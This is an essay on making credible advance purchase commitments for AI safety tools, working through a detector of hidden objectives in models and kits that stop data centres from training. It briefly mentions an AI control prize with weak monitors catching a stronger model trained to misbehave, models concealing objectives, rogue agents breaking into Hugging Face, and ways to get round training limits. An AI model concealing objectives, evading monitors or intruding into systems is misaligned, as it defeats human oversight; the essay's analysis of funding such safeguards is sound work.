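Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed two trading days later at $87.64, down more than a fifth but still about 5.6% above their $83 offer price. Canelakes calculates that over the same days the estimated value of the company's and its employees' charitable commitments fell from $156 billion to about $144 billion.

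Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost about 64% of its value in 2022. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million that year to charities recommended by GiveWell, but cut the figure to $350 million after the fall in share prices reduced its main donors' wealth. It broke no contract, but even this careful funder with an excellent record cut its plan by 30% within a year.

Suppose a donor backs the $100 million promise with shares. If the shares may lose a fraction f of their value before payment, the donor needs to start with

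$100 million / (1 − f).

To survive a 50% fall, the donor needs shares worth $200 million at the start. The requirement rises quickly for larger falls:

| Fall before payment | Shares needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 20% | $125 million |
| 50% | $200 million |
| 64%, as Meta fell in 2022 | $278 million |
| 80% | $500 million |

A developer can tolerate some of this risk. Suppose the donor has only $100 million in shares, with a one-in-five chance that they halve in value by delivery and otherwise hold their value. The developer can expect $90 million on average, which is more than the $76 million it needs. But if there is also a 10% risk of a dispute over price and a 10% risk of a mistake by the adjudicator, either of which would leave the developer with the $10 million the tool is worth elsewhere, the average drops to about $75 million and the developer should decline the deal.

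In practice the risks would probably occur together. A slump in AI shares would leave the tool's other customers with less to spend, so M would fall at the same time as the promised payment. If the slump followed a serious safety failure, the donor would be least able to pay when the detector was most needed. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* makes the same point about independent scrutiny of AI in general, whose budget increasingly depends on the valuations of the companies under scrutiny.

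A donor could simply sell the shares now and hold $100 million in cash or government bonds. Giving the shares to a charity before the sale avoids capital gains tax. But many donors would hate to sell, because they expect AI shares to keep rising. *AI safety prizes*, by Oscar Delaney, counts the delay as an advantage of prizes, because if investments grow fast, paying later could easily make the donor's money go twice as far. That gain depends on keeping the money in assets that may crash, which makes the promise hard to believe.

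A compromise would be to put $200 million of shares in escrow and instruct the bank to sell them all if their value drops to $120 million. The donor keeps the gains if the price rises, and the developer is covered unless the shares lose more than another sixth of their value before the bank can sell. That is not a wide margin, since Anthropic's shares fell about 13% between the opening and the close on their first day. The donor can't do this until they are free to transfer the shares, which for Anthropic's co-founders could mean late 2027.

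### Two proposals for paying on results

Delaney's July 2026 post is one of two proposals that year for philanthropists to use pull funding on AI safety at scale. Besides hardware, he suggests a prize for AI control, the study of how to use an AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Entrants would build a monitor from a weak model to catch the harmful actions of a stronger model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The rules would set a minimum detection rate and a maximum computing budget. A purchase contract could use these terms almost unchanged.

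Delaney is more doubtful about alignment. A grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars could go to whoever "solves" it, if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with high confidence that the solution worked. But no developer could sensibly estimate the chance of convincing such a panel, and Delaney prefers smaller awards for progress along the way.

The other proposal, an entry in an essay contest about how to run the OpenAI Foundation, recommends spending a few million dollars on design before promising billions. Experts would list many outcomes and value them, perhaps by dividing play money among them. Lawyers, economists and forecasters would then work out which outcomes could support a contract. One example is a cheap security measure that independent forecasters judge to lower the risk of model theft by a stated percentage. Using forecasters' opinions avoids writing a technical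 standard, but a developer can't test its product against those opinions while building it.

Delaney acknowledges that prizes have drawbacks. If the goal is badly specified, entrants will optimise for its wording and miss its purpose. A panel of experts can correct for that, but it takes up scarce time and rewards work that looks good to the panel. Prizes also discourage open science, because a team that shares an early result may help a rival win. Several teams may then repeat the same failed experiments. He suggests paying for partial results, and even for promising failures, on condition that the team publishes them. For the detector, a funder might pay $10 million of the $100 million this way, which would also give a small developer some cash before delivery.

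More recently, a reader of the contest entry objected that problems clear enough for a prize may be the ones AI can already work on by itself. If so, $100 million is far too much to promise, and a funder that waited could get the tool for little more than the cost of computing.

Even when the money is safe, a philanthropic promise is most likely to fail at the judging stage. Escrow would not have helped the XPRIZE teams whose entries the judges rejected.

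Entrants do tolerate some vagueness. XPRIZE's current competition for desalinating seawater has 143 qualified teams, though it will reward the team that works "most sustainably" at the "lowest total cost" and lets expert judges weigh factors such as how teams handle waste brine. But a company that learns to desalinate water cheaply can sell the technology whether or not it wins. The developer of a detector with three or four possible customers has much less chance of recovering its costs without the prize. It should insist on being paid if it passes the agreed test, and on judges using their discretion only to award a bonus.

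### Donors who own the companies under test

A detector might find something embarrassing in a model made by the company that made the donor rich. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund held shares worth about $74 billion in late November, so a 1% fall in their price would cost it $740 million, over seven times the price of the detector. A report that Claude was concealing an objective could easily cause a fall that large. The fund would therefore have a stronger financial reason to keep a good detector off the market than to save the purchase price.

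The fund is also a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. Anthropic chose this structure so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. But the structure should worry a developer, because Anthropic controls the fund, and if Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors would probably have a claim on the fund's value.

The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position. It controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it, and Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, announced the foundation's 2026 spending.

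Coefficient Giving's conflict is less direct. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, but he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, also now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Berger responds that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

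Coefficient's grantees have at least shown that they can examine a frontier AI company. Redwood Research received about $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025. It sent its chief scientist to OpenAI for six days, with two researchers from the evaluator METR, to investigate the agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. No evidence has emerged that the funding affected the findings. But OpenAI is Anthropic's rival, and an equally public investigation of Anthropic would be a harder test.

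Donors can reduce the conflict by giving up control. When OpenAI contributed to the Alignment Project, it left the selection process to UK AISI and paid for projects that experts had already reviewed, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Delaney thinks clear criteria and independent judges would ease worries about money from AI companies' employees, but not remove them. For the detector, the donor could hand over the money before the research began and have no say in choosing the adjudicator, who would test the detector on models from several companies, including the donor's own.

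The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, so unlike Coefficient, it could have the company sign the contract too and promise the adjudicator access to its models on the day the detector is ready.

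## Would frontier AI companies keep a joint promise to buy?

Frontier AI companies could run a detector of hidden objectives on their own models without asking anyone for access. They can also easily afford one. If four companies split the $100 million order equally, each would owe $25 million, about 0.5% of what OpenAI considered paying for Goodfire.

Frontier AI companies already sign contracts years ahead for things they want badly enough. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports, citing Anthropic's share registration, that the company buys most of its computing power under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips. A purchase contract for the detector would be equally enforceable and wouldn't have to wait for an appropriation. The developer's doubts are about whether the companies would sign such a contract and how hard they would try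 to get out of it.

### Why a developer might doubt them

A company that could copy the finished detector for $5 million would save $20 million by abandoning its $25 million share. If nobody has signed, the companies can also bargain the price down.

Competition also tempts companies to avoid the detector, because a suspicious finding a week before a launch could delay a product worth far more than $25 million. A company might dispute the result, or pay for the licence and never run the tool. Paying without running it would satisfy the detector's developer but make nobody safer, so the contract should require companies to run the detector as well as buy it.

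A joint promise also depends on what happens to the other companies when one withdraws. Suppose each of the four companies is 90% likely to pay, and the developer can recover a tenth of any unpaid share by selling elsewhere. In the worked example, the developer needs to expect to receive about $76 million on delivery.

| Terms of the joint promise | Expected receipts if companies withdraw independently | Does the developer invest? |
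|---|---|---|
| Four separate orders of $25 million | $91 million | Yes |
| All the orders lapse if one company withdraws | $69 million | No |
| Each company guarantees the whole $100 million | Almost $100 million | Yes |

Companies might well ask for the lapse clause, since none wants to pay for a safety check that its rivals skip. Each company would then have to be about 93% reliable for the developer to invest. But the companies may not act independently. If a single event, such as the arrival of a cheap substitute, would make all four withdraw at once, every version of the promise is worth the same $91 million.

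### When an early commitment is cheap

Two economic models from autumn 2026 help explain what the companies would gain or lose by committing early. Neither is about purchase commitments, so the connection is partly my inference.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI company that sells access to its model to several competing businesses. The company first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each customer over the access fee. The customers then add their own safety training and compete for consumers. Accidents cost the customers money, so they will pay more for a safer model. But the AI company has already spent its safety budget when the bargaining starts, and it receives only part of the benefit.

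How far this reduces investment depends on two numbers. Let φ be the AI company's bargaining power, and let ρ measure how well its general safety training carries over to customers' particular tasks, both between 0 and 1. If customers pay by subscription and still do some safety training themselves, the company's investment as a fraction of the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit is

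φ^(1/(1 − ρ)).

If both numbers are one half, the company invests a quarter of that level. It invests even less if it charges for each unit of text. The customers would collectively gain by paying for more safety, but they don't do so when each negotiates its fee separately.

If buying a detector works like other safety investment, an AI company acting alone would buy less than even its own customers would want. A joint commitment might therefore be easier to sustain if large customers, such as banks, contributed to it. In Tsoy's model, competition generally makes the customers themselves invest more than the industry's profit would justify, so competition isn't always the problem.

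The model has only one AI company, whose customers are identical, and it assumes that access to AI doesn't let one customer drive the others out of business. It also leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main reason to want a detector of hidden objectives.

Gan deals more directly with timing. In Gan's model, an AI company starts by putting 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, 5% into making them safer and 45% into serving customers. A regulator has to fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. It wants to minimise the chance of catastrophe without taking too much from customers or delaying progress too long.

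Fixing the shares early adds little catastrophe risk if safety research does not also make models more capable. Gan tests 13 ways safety research might work. In the ten where it does not advance capability, at the main budget, the early rule leaves catastrophe risk within 0.15 percentage points of what a better-informed regulator could achieve with a fixed rule. Where safety research does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points.

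The side effect makes the rule cost customers less than the regulator expected, and a regulator who had known this in advance would have used the saving for more safety. Without the side effect, the regulator knows from the start how much the rule will cost customers, whatever the outcome of the research.

A promise to pay a fixed price for a tool that passes a test similarly has a known maximum cost. Companies could therefore make it early without much risk of overpaying by more than they had planned. They would risk more by fixing the quantity too low, if the detector also turned out to help them build better models. (In that case they would probably want to buy more anyway.)

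Gan assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its computing power and enforce how it is divided, and that the company has no aims of its own. When those assumptions fail, even a commitment that requires little of the company can be hard to believe. Telling safety research from capability research is difficult even for an inspector with full access.

In the model, the most dangerous period lasts only 18 months at full speed, so a detector that takes three years to build would arrive a year and a half too late even if it were ordered on the first day. The model's best rules put more than a third of computing power into safety at the start, because early knowledge protects against everything that follows. These numbers come from one forecasting group's worked example and are not estimates, but they are a reason to order tools that take months to build.

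### How Frontier buys carbon removal

Frontier, a carbon removal buyer unrelated to frontier AI, is the best example of companies jointly promising to buy a product that barely exists. Its suppliers take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it for a thousand years or more. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched it in April 2022 with $925 million to spend by 2030. Other companies have joined since, including JPMorgan Chase and H&M, and the total has grown to $1.8 billion.

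Stripe owns Frontier and employs its staff. Each member decides how much it will spend each year. Frontier adds up these sums, examines possible suppliers with help from outside scientists, and arranges purchases for the members. The members' commitments to Frontier are separate from the contracts with suppliers, so a start-up without a contract cannot claim any of the $1.8 billion that members have promised to the group.

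Frontier makes two kinds of purchase. For a young firm testing a new method, it offers a prepurchase, in which the buyers pay upfront, usually about $500,000, for a small quantity. They accept that the firm may never deliver, so this works much like a grant. For a firm that is ready to build a plant, it offers an offtake agreement, a binding contract to buy a set quantity at a set price on delivery.

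Frontier's buyers signed their first offtake agreement in May 2023 with Charm Industrial, which turns plant waste into oil and pumps it underground. They agreed to pay $53 million for the removal of 112,000 tons of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2030, or about $473 a ton. Charm raised $100 million from investors the following month. The contract was not the only reason, since Charm had other customers too, but purchase commitments are supposed to attract this kind of private investment.

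Suppliers have delivered only a small share of the orders so far, because many still have to build their plants. Most of the money is due only on delivery, so the members haven't yet had to pay most of it. So far, Frontier has shown only that companies will sign long contracts and that investors take those contracts seriously. It won't be clear until about 2030 whether the buyers will pay large bills for a product they no longer find fashionable.

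Buyers outside Frontier have been less steady. Microsoft has bought most of the long-lasting carbon removal sold worldwide. It reportedly paused new purchases in 2026, though it said its programme had not ended. A pause does not cancel signed contracts, but it hurts a start-up that built a plant hoping for more orders.

Two of Frontier's founding members, Alphabet and Meta, compete in AI, so rivals can share a purchasing body. But they don't compete on carbon removal. Neither can produce it more cheaply with its own engineers, and a delivered ton can't reveal anything embarrassing about the buyer's main product. Members who want to leave Frontier would mostly be responding to budget cuts and changing attitudes to climate policy. An AI company would have similar reasons to abandon a promise to buy a detector. It would also have stronger ones, because it competes with the other buyers in AI,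 might be able to build a detector more cheaply itself, and might not want the detector to expose problems in its own models.

A consortium could still copy Frontier's two-stage design. It might pay ten developers $500,000 each for early prototypes, then sign a large order with the two that came closest to the standard. The early payments would total $5 million, small enough for companies to treat as ordinary research spending.

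### The AI Safety Fund

Frontier AI companies already have a joint fund for safety work, but it is far smaller than Frontier's. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, supports the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund at more than $10 million, including contributions from three foundations and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. Meridian Prime, an outside organisation, administers the fund independently.

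The fund provides push funding through grants for independent research, including work on standard tests that third parties could use to evaluate frontier models. It made its first grants in April 2024, and its latest listed call for proposals, on cyber security, biosecurity and AI agents, closed in January 2025.

The fund is useful evidence that the four companies can put money into a common pool and let somebody else choose the recipients, as a purchase commitment would require. It does little to show that they would commit enough money. Even if they had supplied the whole $10 million, each would have paid about $2.5 million, a tenth of what it would pay for its share of the detector. A developer also could not plan its income around a fund that goes more than a year without inviting applications, although grant-makers often pause between rounds.

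### What happened to earlier promises

Frontier AI companies have made many public safety promises since 2023, so a developer can check how well they have kept them. That year, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including on outside testing and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that eventually signed. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was only 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

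The six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum, the likely members of a buying consortium, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protected its weights well but kept the details secret, perhaps for good security reasons, would score zero. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. Some also suited certain signatories badly, such as companies that mostly don't develop models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and a purchase contract would need to specify this too.

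OpenAI's best-known promise was its July 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to aligning AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team doing this work, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups.

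The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI has not strictly missed its deadline. Nobody outside the company can check its progress, because the pledge named no yearly amounts and no independent body to measure them. The pledge was also less generous than it sounded. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a fifth of today's total will be a twentieth of the total in one year and about an eightieth in two. A developer should want the promise to specify dollars, licences and dates.

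Companies have also changed their safety frameworks, which describe what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic originally promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a more flexible one, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said that pausing alone while less careful rivals continued might leave the world no safer. In April 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so only after announcing the change publicly and checking that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

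Both explanations are reasonable. That should worry a developer more than a weak excuse would, because it means even a sensible, well-meaning company can decide that a safety promise no longer makes sense once its rivals behave differently. Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts this. A company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, but it needs the developer's agreement to change a contract. The record therefore gives developers a reason to insist on a contract, and it doesn't show that the companies would break one.

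### A "morally binding" accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is the closest the companies have come to a joint promise that could create work for outside firms. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check whether this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

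Duball reported that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. The wording leaves the companies much choice. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the requirement that they "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

In December the companies agreed on deadlines. Each is to form its internal team and publish a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, the same deadline as for hiring an auditor, according to Stan. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, since the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

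The accord sets dates, so it is easier to check than the 2023 commitments, but it still has no auditor qualifications, definition of independence or rules on conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair, because a company could hire a firm that had helped to design the controls or leave its worst risks out of the auditor's instructions.

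Some agreements with outside evaluators already exist. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It had promised stronger outside assessment only the month before.

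On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements that let four evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its internal models, source code and training data, according to 钛媒体's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge on 12 September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz accepts that it may satisfy the accord, which demands less, and hopes that OpenAI will use the pilot as a step towards the fuller version.

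None of these agreements is publicly known to run for several years or to oblige a company to buy anything later, and OpenAI's first assessments are pilots. A tool developer could not borrow against these agreements, though they might help it indirectly. An evaluator with access to a model's internal workings is a plausible customer for a detector, which would raise M, the tool's value without the promised buyer. Evaluators could also try early versions and find out what a fair test would look like.

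The roles can quickly overlap. Goodfire, for example, now assesses OpenAI, which considered buying Goodfire a few months earlier. If Goodfire built the detector, another body would have to judge it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. This body could write the standard for a joint purchase, but it should not decide whether a tool has passed, because its founders would save money whenever a tool failed.

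### Rivals buying together

Competition law gives companies a real reason to be cautious about buying jointly, though they can also use it as an excuse not to. The usual fear is that large buyers will agree to force down a supplier's price, which is hold-up by several customers at once.

In the United States, a bare agreement among rivals on the price they will pay is illegal whatever its effects, and anyone it harms can sue for three times the damage. Courts are more lenient with genuine joint purchasing and weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. Federal guidance for health care providers, withdrawn in 2023, gave a rough idea of what was safe. It protected joint purchases that made up less than 35% of a product's sales and cost each competing member less than 20% of its revenue. The detector would easily have met the revenue test, but a consortium of nearly all its possible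 customers would have failed the sales test.

The European Union's 2023 guidelines similarly distinguish joint purchasing from a buyers' cartel. Under the guidelines, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause harm if the members' combined share is no more than 15% of both the market in which they buy and the market in which they sell. The largest AI companies would exceed both limits. Their agreement would not automatically be illegal, but they would have to show that it did not restrict competition, or that its benefits outweighed the harm and reached consumers.

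An advance purchase commitment should be easier to defend than most joint buying because it openly offers a developer a high price for a product that would otherwise not exist. The more serious danger is that the agreed standard could keep members from exceeding it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. (Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.) AI companies that agreed to buy one detector and nothing better would run a similar risk. The commitment should therefore set a minimum and leave every member free to buy other tools, build its own or test its models more strictly.

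Separate contracts would reduce the risk further. An independent agent could publish the standard and the offered price. Each company would then decide for itself how many licences to order and sign its own contract with the developer. The agent would not share one company's order or release plans with the others. This arrangement would not protect companies that used the agent to pass messages about prices or launches, since courts can treat that as an agreement between the companies. Before signing, the companies could ask the US Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

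The developer would also benefit from separate contracts. If a regulator objected to the group, or one company cited competition law to leave, the other orders would still stand. With three of the four orders left, the developer could collect $75 million plus whatever it earned from other customers. If each company guaranteed the whole $100 million, the developer would be better protected in theory, but the guarantee would tie the rivals more closely together and give each a reason to ask what the others were buying.

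## Can several institutions together make a stronger promise?

Somebody has to pay for a safety tool, judge whether it works, and use it, but one institution doesn't have to do all three. A foundation may have the money but own shares in a company being tested. A safety institute can judge tools it could never afford. The computers the tool has to run on usually belong to companies, which may not want it.

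Dividing the work can also weaken a promise. If the developer gets paid only when a funder, a judge and a user all do what they agreed to do, and each is 90% reliable, the developer's chance of being paid is about 73%. If the funder has to pay as soon as the tool passes, whether or not anyone uses it, the chance rises to 81%. Adding an equally reliable second judge, who steps in if the first fails, raises it to about 89%.

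### Ways to bind a buyer

Escrow protects the developer if the buyer runs out of money or changes its mind. The bank or lawyer holding the money charges little, but has to keep it somewhere safe. If a donor's $100 million would have grown by 15% a year and earns 4% in government bonds instead, three years in escrow cost the donor about $40 million. Many escrow agents release the money only when both sides agree or a court orders it, so the developer should insist on a release condition that makes the adjudicator's certificate enough by itself.

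A trust fund suits a scheme with many suppliers. The trustee legally owns the money and must spend it on the stated purpose, so donors can't redirect it when their interests change. The World Bank held the vaccine donors' money this way. A trust costs more to set up and run than an escrow account. A developer not named in the trust deed may also have no right to sue the trustee, so it still needs a purchase contract.

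A standby letter of credit lets the buyer keep its money invested. A bank promises to pay the developer when it receives certain documents, such as the adjudicator's certificate, and then collects from the buyer. The bank checks only the documents and has to pay even if the buyer objects, unless there is fraud. At a fee of 2% a year, a $100 million letter would cost $6 million over three years, far less than the $40 million in the escrow example. But if the buyer's wealth is in one volatile stock, the bank will ask for collateral, which ties up the buyer's assets again. Letters also expire, usually after a year in the United States if they state no term, so the contract should require the buyer to put cash in escrow if the bank declines to renew.

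A government guarantee is a promise to pay if the buyer doesn't. It needs little cash at the start, and the Education Commission (2022) designed a finance facility in which governments' guarantees stand in for cash. A guarantee protects the seller well if the buyer is a foundation that goes bankrupt, but less well in a dispute, because an ordinary guarantor can usually raise the same objections as the buyer. The government also needs legal authority to give the guarantee, which in America means asking Congress for it.

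A break fee is a sum the buyer owes if it withdraws, and it costs the buyer nothing otherwise. It protects the developer if the buyer changes its mind, but not if the buyer goes bankrupt. In the hidden-objectives detector example, the developer needs about $76 million for a working tool, which is worth $10 million elsewhere. A $66 million fee, due once the tool works, would therefore let the developer invest even if it knew the buyer would withdraw. American courts may refuse to enforce a fee that looks like a punishment, so the contract should explain how the sum reflects the developer's likely loss.

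None of this helps if the judge wrongly rejects the tool. International construction contracts often appoint a dispute board at the start, and neither the client nor the builder can dismiss a member alone. A purchase commitment could appoint its judge the same way, pay for the tests in advance and name a replacement. The drawback is that a bad judge would be hard to remove, and choosing one is a real risk because nobody has judged such a contract before.

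### A permanent home for purchase commitments

Lawyers and economists would have to set up these arrangements from scratch for every tool. The Center for Global Development wants a standing institution, which it calls "the AMC bank", to set them up repeatedly. The bank would standardise contracts, arrange independent verification, make the payments and make long-term commitments more credible. Multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank, could host schemes for poorer countries. But many schemes are too small to justify their own trust fund or fall outside those banks' mandates, and AI safety tools would probably have both problems.

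The centre's post points to a 2022 blog that suggested one way to structure such an institution. *Building a Portfolio of Pull Financing Mechanisms for Climate and Development* (Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué, 2022) considers what kind of institution could manage pull funding and how it would find suitable products, then works through seven possible uses. An earlier Center for Global Development paper, *Navigating the Straits*, says that a facility of this kind must be a large enough part of the market to change what firms do, and must have the skill to write contracts that lead to products people buy and use. For a detector with three or four possible customers, the first condition is easy to meet, but the second is hard.

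Unlike a single-purpose fund, a permanent bank would have a reputation to protect. It would also gain nothing by rejecting a tool if it held the funds in trust and could not keep any unspent money.

It is unclear who would host the AMC bank, and the centre says only that both firms and funders must trust the host. For AI safety tools, a development bank has enough money but the wrong mandate. A new charity could have the right mandate but would have no track record, and a government body could be disrupted by the next reorganisation. The most practical start may be for a small charity to design the contracts while a large commercial bank holds the money. The centre thinks funders can back the schemes it has already designed without waiting for the AMC bank, and a first order of safety tools needn't wait either.

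Such a bank might not need all its cash in advance. Devex's *How to get vaccines to poorer countries quicker in the next pandemic* describes a proposed facility with a line of credit that would go unused until a pandemic began. In a later Devex article, *Can a funding mechanism ensure future vaccine equity*, the researchers suggest that bond investors or a bank could carry the credit risk. A line of credit would be cheaper than holding idle cash, but a developer should check when the lender may refuse.

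### Devices that stop a data centre from training AI

The best candidate for a shared commitment may be a piece of hardware. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Early in the plan, the two countries stop new training runs and convert existing data centres so that they can run AI models for customers but can't train large new ones.

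In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, explains that having conversion kits ready would let data centres keep working during a pause. Governments could enforce a pause today by sending people to check that the chips are switched off, but customers would lose the use of them. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and he thinks a crash programme to get the whole system working would take six to 18 months. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary on a draft AI treaty, optimistically estimates that retrofitting old chips for secure monitoring could take one to two years, provided somebody is already tracking them.

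A kit could exploit the much faster connections that training needs compared with running a finished model. Thousands of chips training one model must keep sharing large updates to it, while a small group of chips running a finished model mostly receives questions and sends out answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests leaving fast links within each small group and slowing the links between groups, using a physical switch that inspectors can see. It gives 400 gigabits per second as a standard speed and 1 megabit per second as a possible limit.

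A full update to a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes 20 seconds at the standard speed and about 93 days at the limit. A 1,000-word answer takes about a twentieth of a second at the limit. But a busy group of chips answers thousands of people at once, so a usable kit might have to allow 80 megabits per second. At that speed, the full update takes about 28 hours.

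The limit has two weaknesses. A group can still train a small model by itself, and researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. If a developer compressed each update a hundredfold, 28 hours would become 17 minutes.

### A promise written out

*AI safety prizes* suggested an advance market commitment for a set number of these kits but gave no terms. The terms, prices and probabilities below are illustrative, and no institution has agreed to any of them.

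The central promise could fit in one sentence: "The fund will pay $15,000 for each of the first 10,000 kits delivered by the first registered supplier whose kit passes the attached test." If each kit covers one rack of 72 chips, a common arrangement in Nvidia's recent machines, 10,000 kits would cover 720,000 chips. That is a serious first order, but it covers far fewer than all the world's AI chips.

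| Term | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Payer | A philanthropic fund puts $150 million in escrow before work begins |
| Judge | A government AI safety institute, paid in advance; a named private laboratory takes over if testing hasn't started within 90 days |
| Users | Data-centre operators agree to install the kits once a law or treaty requires it |
| Test | Attackers who control all the data centre's software have 30 days to beat the 80-megabit limit; the kit must not slow an agreed set of models by more than 5% or reveal the operator's data |
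| Deadline | Suppliers register in January 2027 and submit kits by 31 December 2029 |
| If no kit passes | The bank sends the money to a research charity named at the start |

The test's last two requirements resemble those in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). That paper describes a different device, which records all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The device must add as little delay as possible and must not let the inspector extract the owner's secrets. The institute could run the whole test on openly available models, so it wouldn't depend on frontier AI companies for access, whereas it would for a detector of hidden objectives.

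Each supplier signs the contract when it registers, so the fund can't withdraw the offer while the research is under way. If the first kit passes and the bank doesn't pay, the supplier can sue the bank for the money and the fund for breach of contract. It can't sue the institute just because it dislikes the result, but it can ask an arbitrator to order a new test if the institute broke the written procedure. The fund can sue a supplier that delivers faulty kits or an operator that signed but refuses to install them. Nobody can sue a government for deciding not to require the kits. Unspent money goes to another charity, so the donor has no financial reason to hope for a failure.

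The operators' promise is the weakest part. As Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, American data centres are privately owned, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide property disputes. A company has little reason to install a device that makes its chips less useful unless its rivals must install it too. So the supplier gets paid when it delivers the kits to the fund's warehouse, even if they stay there.

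Suppose the kit costs $20 million and takes two years to develop, each copy costs $5,000 to make, and the supplier thinks it has a 50% chance of being first to pass. The full order is worth $100 million after manufacturing costs. If the kit is worth $5 million without the order and the discount rate is 15%, the supplier needs to be about 50% sure that it will be paid for a kit that passes.

That $5 million may be too low. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple expect AI developers, data-centre owners and their customers to want hardware that verifies what a computer is doing. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* also mentions a commercial use, showing customers that they are getting the model they paid for. But these customers want proof about their own work, and few would pay for a device that stops them from training.

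### Three shocks

If a new government closes the institute in 2028, the money is safe with the bank, and the private laboratory takes over the testing. A resulting six-month payment delay would raise the supplier's break-even belief from 50% to about 54%, which is tolerable. The new government may also drop any plan to require the kits. The supplier would then still get paid, but the fund would own kits that nobody has to install.

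If AI shares halve the following year, the promise is still worth as much as before because the escrow account holds cash. The bigger risk is that the supplier's own investors may refuse to put in the second year's money, and a promise of payment on delivery doesn't cover wages in the meantime. The supplier could borrow against the contract, but a lender would worry that the kit has only an even chance of winning the order.

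Then a frontier AI company releases a free substitute. This is plausible because companies have their own reasons to verify what their computers do. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic has publicly committed to a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others can tell which model produced them. That would compete with some verification products, but it would fail the fund's test because it wouldn't stop the same chips from training another model overnight. If the contract loosely allowed the fund to withdraw when "an equivalent product" appeared, the two sides would argue over whether this substitute counted.

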